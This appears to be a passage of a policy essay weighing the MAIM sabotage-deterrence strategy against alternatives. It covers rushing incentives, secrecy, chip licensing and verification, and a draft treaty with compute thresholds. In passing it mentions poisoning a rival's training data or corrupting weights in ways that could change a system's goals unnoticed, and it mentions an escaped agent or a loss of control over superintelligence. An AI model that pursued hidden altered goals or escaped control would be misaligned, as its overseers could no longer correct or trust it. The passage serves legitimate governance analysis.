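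The RAND researchers mainly feared a war started by someone misjudging a rival's progress. Mazarr quotes their warning of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. Whichever reached superintelligence before being attacked could probably prevent the attack, so both would have a strong reason to finish quickly.

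Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Frightened governments would consider attacking anyway, and would be more likely to misunderstand each other if they had never discussed red lines or allowed inspections. They are right that the fear does not depend on their proposal, but MAIM also asks states to leave their data centres vulnerable, which could make a crisis worse.

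Mazarr, like Schelling, favours forces that can survive an attack. Mazarr argues that fear of certain retaliation kept the peace during the Cold War, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat to strike first, and proposes that the superpowers promise not to attack each other's AI projects while dispersing and protecting their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient instead of trying to win the race or limit its pace.

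Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small advances, with serious but limited accidents along the way. If so, better cybersecurity and disaster recovery would help against accidents even if builders did not recognise the danger. They would do little against an AGI that could permanently overpower humanity. Protecting data centres against foreign sabotage would also remove the check that MAIM provides, because other states could no longer stop a builder who was about to make a terrible mistake.

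### Hurrying, hiding and cutting safety work

A state that expects sabotage can try to finish its AGI project before the sabotage succeeds. Suppose a government would gain 1,000 from a working AGI and lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, and its project costs 100 whatever happens. Careful work takes twelve months and has a 5% risk of catastrophe, while rushed work takes six months and has a 20% risk. Each month, rivals have some chance of permanently ending the project.

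| Monthly chance that sabotage succeeds | Payoff from careful work | Payoff from rushing | Government's best choice | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 500 | Work carefully | 5% |
| 10% | 154 | 219 | Rush | 11% |
| 20% | −38 | 57 | Rush | 5% |
| 30% | −88 | −29 | Don't build | 0% |

With a 10% chance of sabotage each month, the project has a 28% chance of surviving a year but a 53% chance of surviving six months. The government therefore rushes, which roughly doubles the risk of catastrophe. The threat reduces the risk only if it is strong enough to stop the project, or if the government would have rushed anyway. In the second case, a 10% monthly chance of sabotage cuts the risk from 20% to 11%. MAIM is therefore more useful against already reckless states than careful ones.

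Hendrycks and Khoja want the threat to target especially risky methods, such as a recursion, so that a builder has a reason to choose safer ones. If rivals left careful projects alone, the government in the example would go back to working carefully. But rivals who fear domination have a reason to attack careful projects too, and a promise to spare them might be hard to believe as those projects approached superintelligence.

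A state could also respond to threats of sabotage by hiding its projects. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would fortify its projects, keep their progress secret and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements. The strategy looks much worse for preventing accidents, because a secret project would be less likely to let in outside evaluators or report an escaped agent. Rendall and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks and for rivals to cooperate on safety.

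Protecting a project also costs money. Hendrycks and Khoja count this as an advantage, since it leaves less money for research. But the builder decides which research to cut, and a builder that sees little danger may cut safety research first. Rendall and colleagues say that races already tend to take time and resources from safety research. The threat of sabotage could add to that pressure.

Some kinds of sabotage might cause the accident they are supposed to prevent. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests poisoning a rival's training data and corrupting its model's weights. Developers would notice a large drop in performance but might miss a change in the system's goals. The paper also lists stealing weights as a covert attack. According to a comment defending the paper on Wildeford and Delaney's post, theft narrows the gap between rivals. Theft would also give a dangerous system to a second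 builder, who might be less careful than the first.

### Companies, small states and terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues would deny terrorists and small hostile states the means to build or run dangerous AI rather than rely on threats, because these groups' reactions are harder to predict. Advanced chips would be controlled much as governments control enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identified each chip and its recipient. Officials would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still there. Chips could also measure signal delays to determine which country they were in, and shut down if someone had smuggled them abroad.

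Developers would also have to guard their models' weights against theft and stop malicious users from getting dangerous help. These measures don't depend on what anyone intends or believes. For example, a group without enough chips cannot build an AGI, whether on purpose or by mistake.

A licensing system that screens for terrorists and smugglers would approve most careless builders, because they are ordinary companies with no hostile plans. Restraining them is a job for their own governments, and MAIM could help indirectly. If rivals threaten to sabotage a company's project, its government may prefer to stop the company first. This works best when a few powerful governments control all the important builders. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few had the computing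 power to be dangerous, but finding and threatening every one that acquired it would be harder than watching one superpower.

Control over chips and weights may also weaken over time, because open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months and better algorithms need fewer chips.

### Setting the limit earlier

Abecassis favours drawing the red line at a step that a builder would take long before it had dangerous AI, such as making advanced chips or concentrating many of them in one place. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under its terms, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until researchers had learned to build it safely.

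| What the agreement covers | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Groups of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Prohibited |

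The upper limit is a tenth of the one in Sanders and Casar's bill. It is also lower than the amount of computation used to train some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

A limit on training operations is a much better red line for preventing accidents than a recursion, because a developer's optimism, however sincere, cannot change a count of operations. The limit also leaves more time to respond. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because controls become harder once one exists.

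The limit on chips slows secret violations. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly two years to perform 10²⁴ operations if they ran at half their top speed using low-precision arithmetic. But they could pass 10²² operations in about a week, so an unmonitored group could still do some of the training that requires approval.

Improving algorithms are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, training that takes 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in just over four years and would no longer require approval. Some advances are also sudden, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. The agreement therefore bans research as well as large training runs. Inspectors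 would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training used only permitted methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, which makes enforcement more practical than it sounds.

The research ban is still the hardest part to enforce, because satellite photographs can't reveal ideas. It is also the rule a well-meaning scientist could most easily break by mistake, perhaps by finding a more efficient way to train a medical model. To reduce this risk, the draft bans as little as possible and protects specific uses such as self-driving cars.

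*Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses a voluntary moratorium as ineffective because militaries want the abilities it would ban. Scher and colleagues' treaty partly meets that objection by providing for enforcement. Its coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions against a violator and could go on to disrupt the violator's project. Like MAIM, the treaty would ultimately depend on sabotage or force, but states would have agreed on the limit beforehand, and a violator would be further from having anything dangerous.

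Enforcement against a superpower would still be difficult. If China or the United States left the agreement, the other would face most of the problems that critics find in MAIM. The chips would still exist, so a state could resume development quickly. Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, and propose reaching it in stages.

### Helping rivals avoid accidents

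Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid the race. If winning would give a state a decisive military advantage, its rivals have a motive to start a war before it wins. Even a state that won might lose control of the system.

Rendall and colleagues largely agree, and think the United States and China can still avoid such a race. They see no clear sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and note that the United States has repeatedly loosened controls on advanced chip sales to China. American talk of a race could provoke a real one. They are cautious about a moratorium because states might not accept the necessary monitoring, and better algorithms may eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

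Safety research may offer more hope. No state benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share any method that prevents this. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about the coded locks on its nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods could also get around the unilateralist's curse, because one country that solves the problem can give everyone else the solution.

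This could reduce accidents among builders who already want to avoid them. But a builder convinced that its system is safe would have little reason to adopt a method that takes more time or reduces performance.
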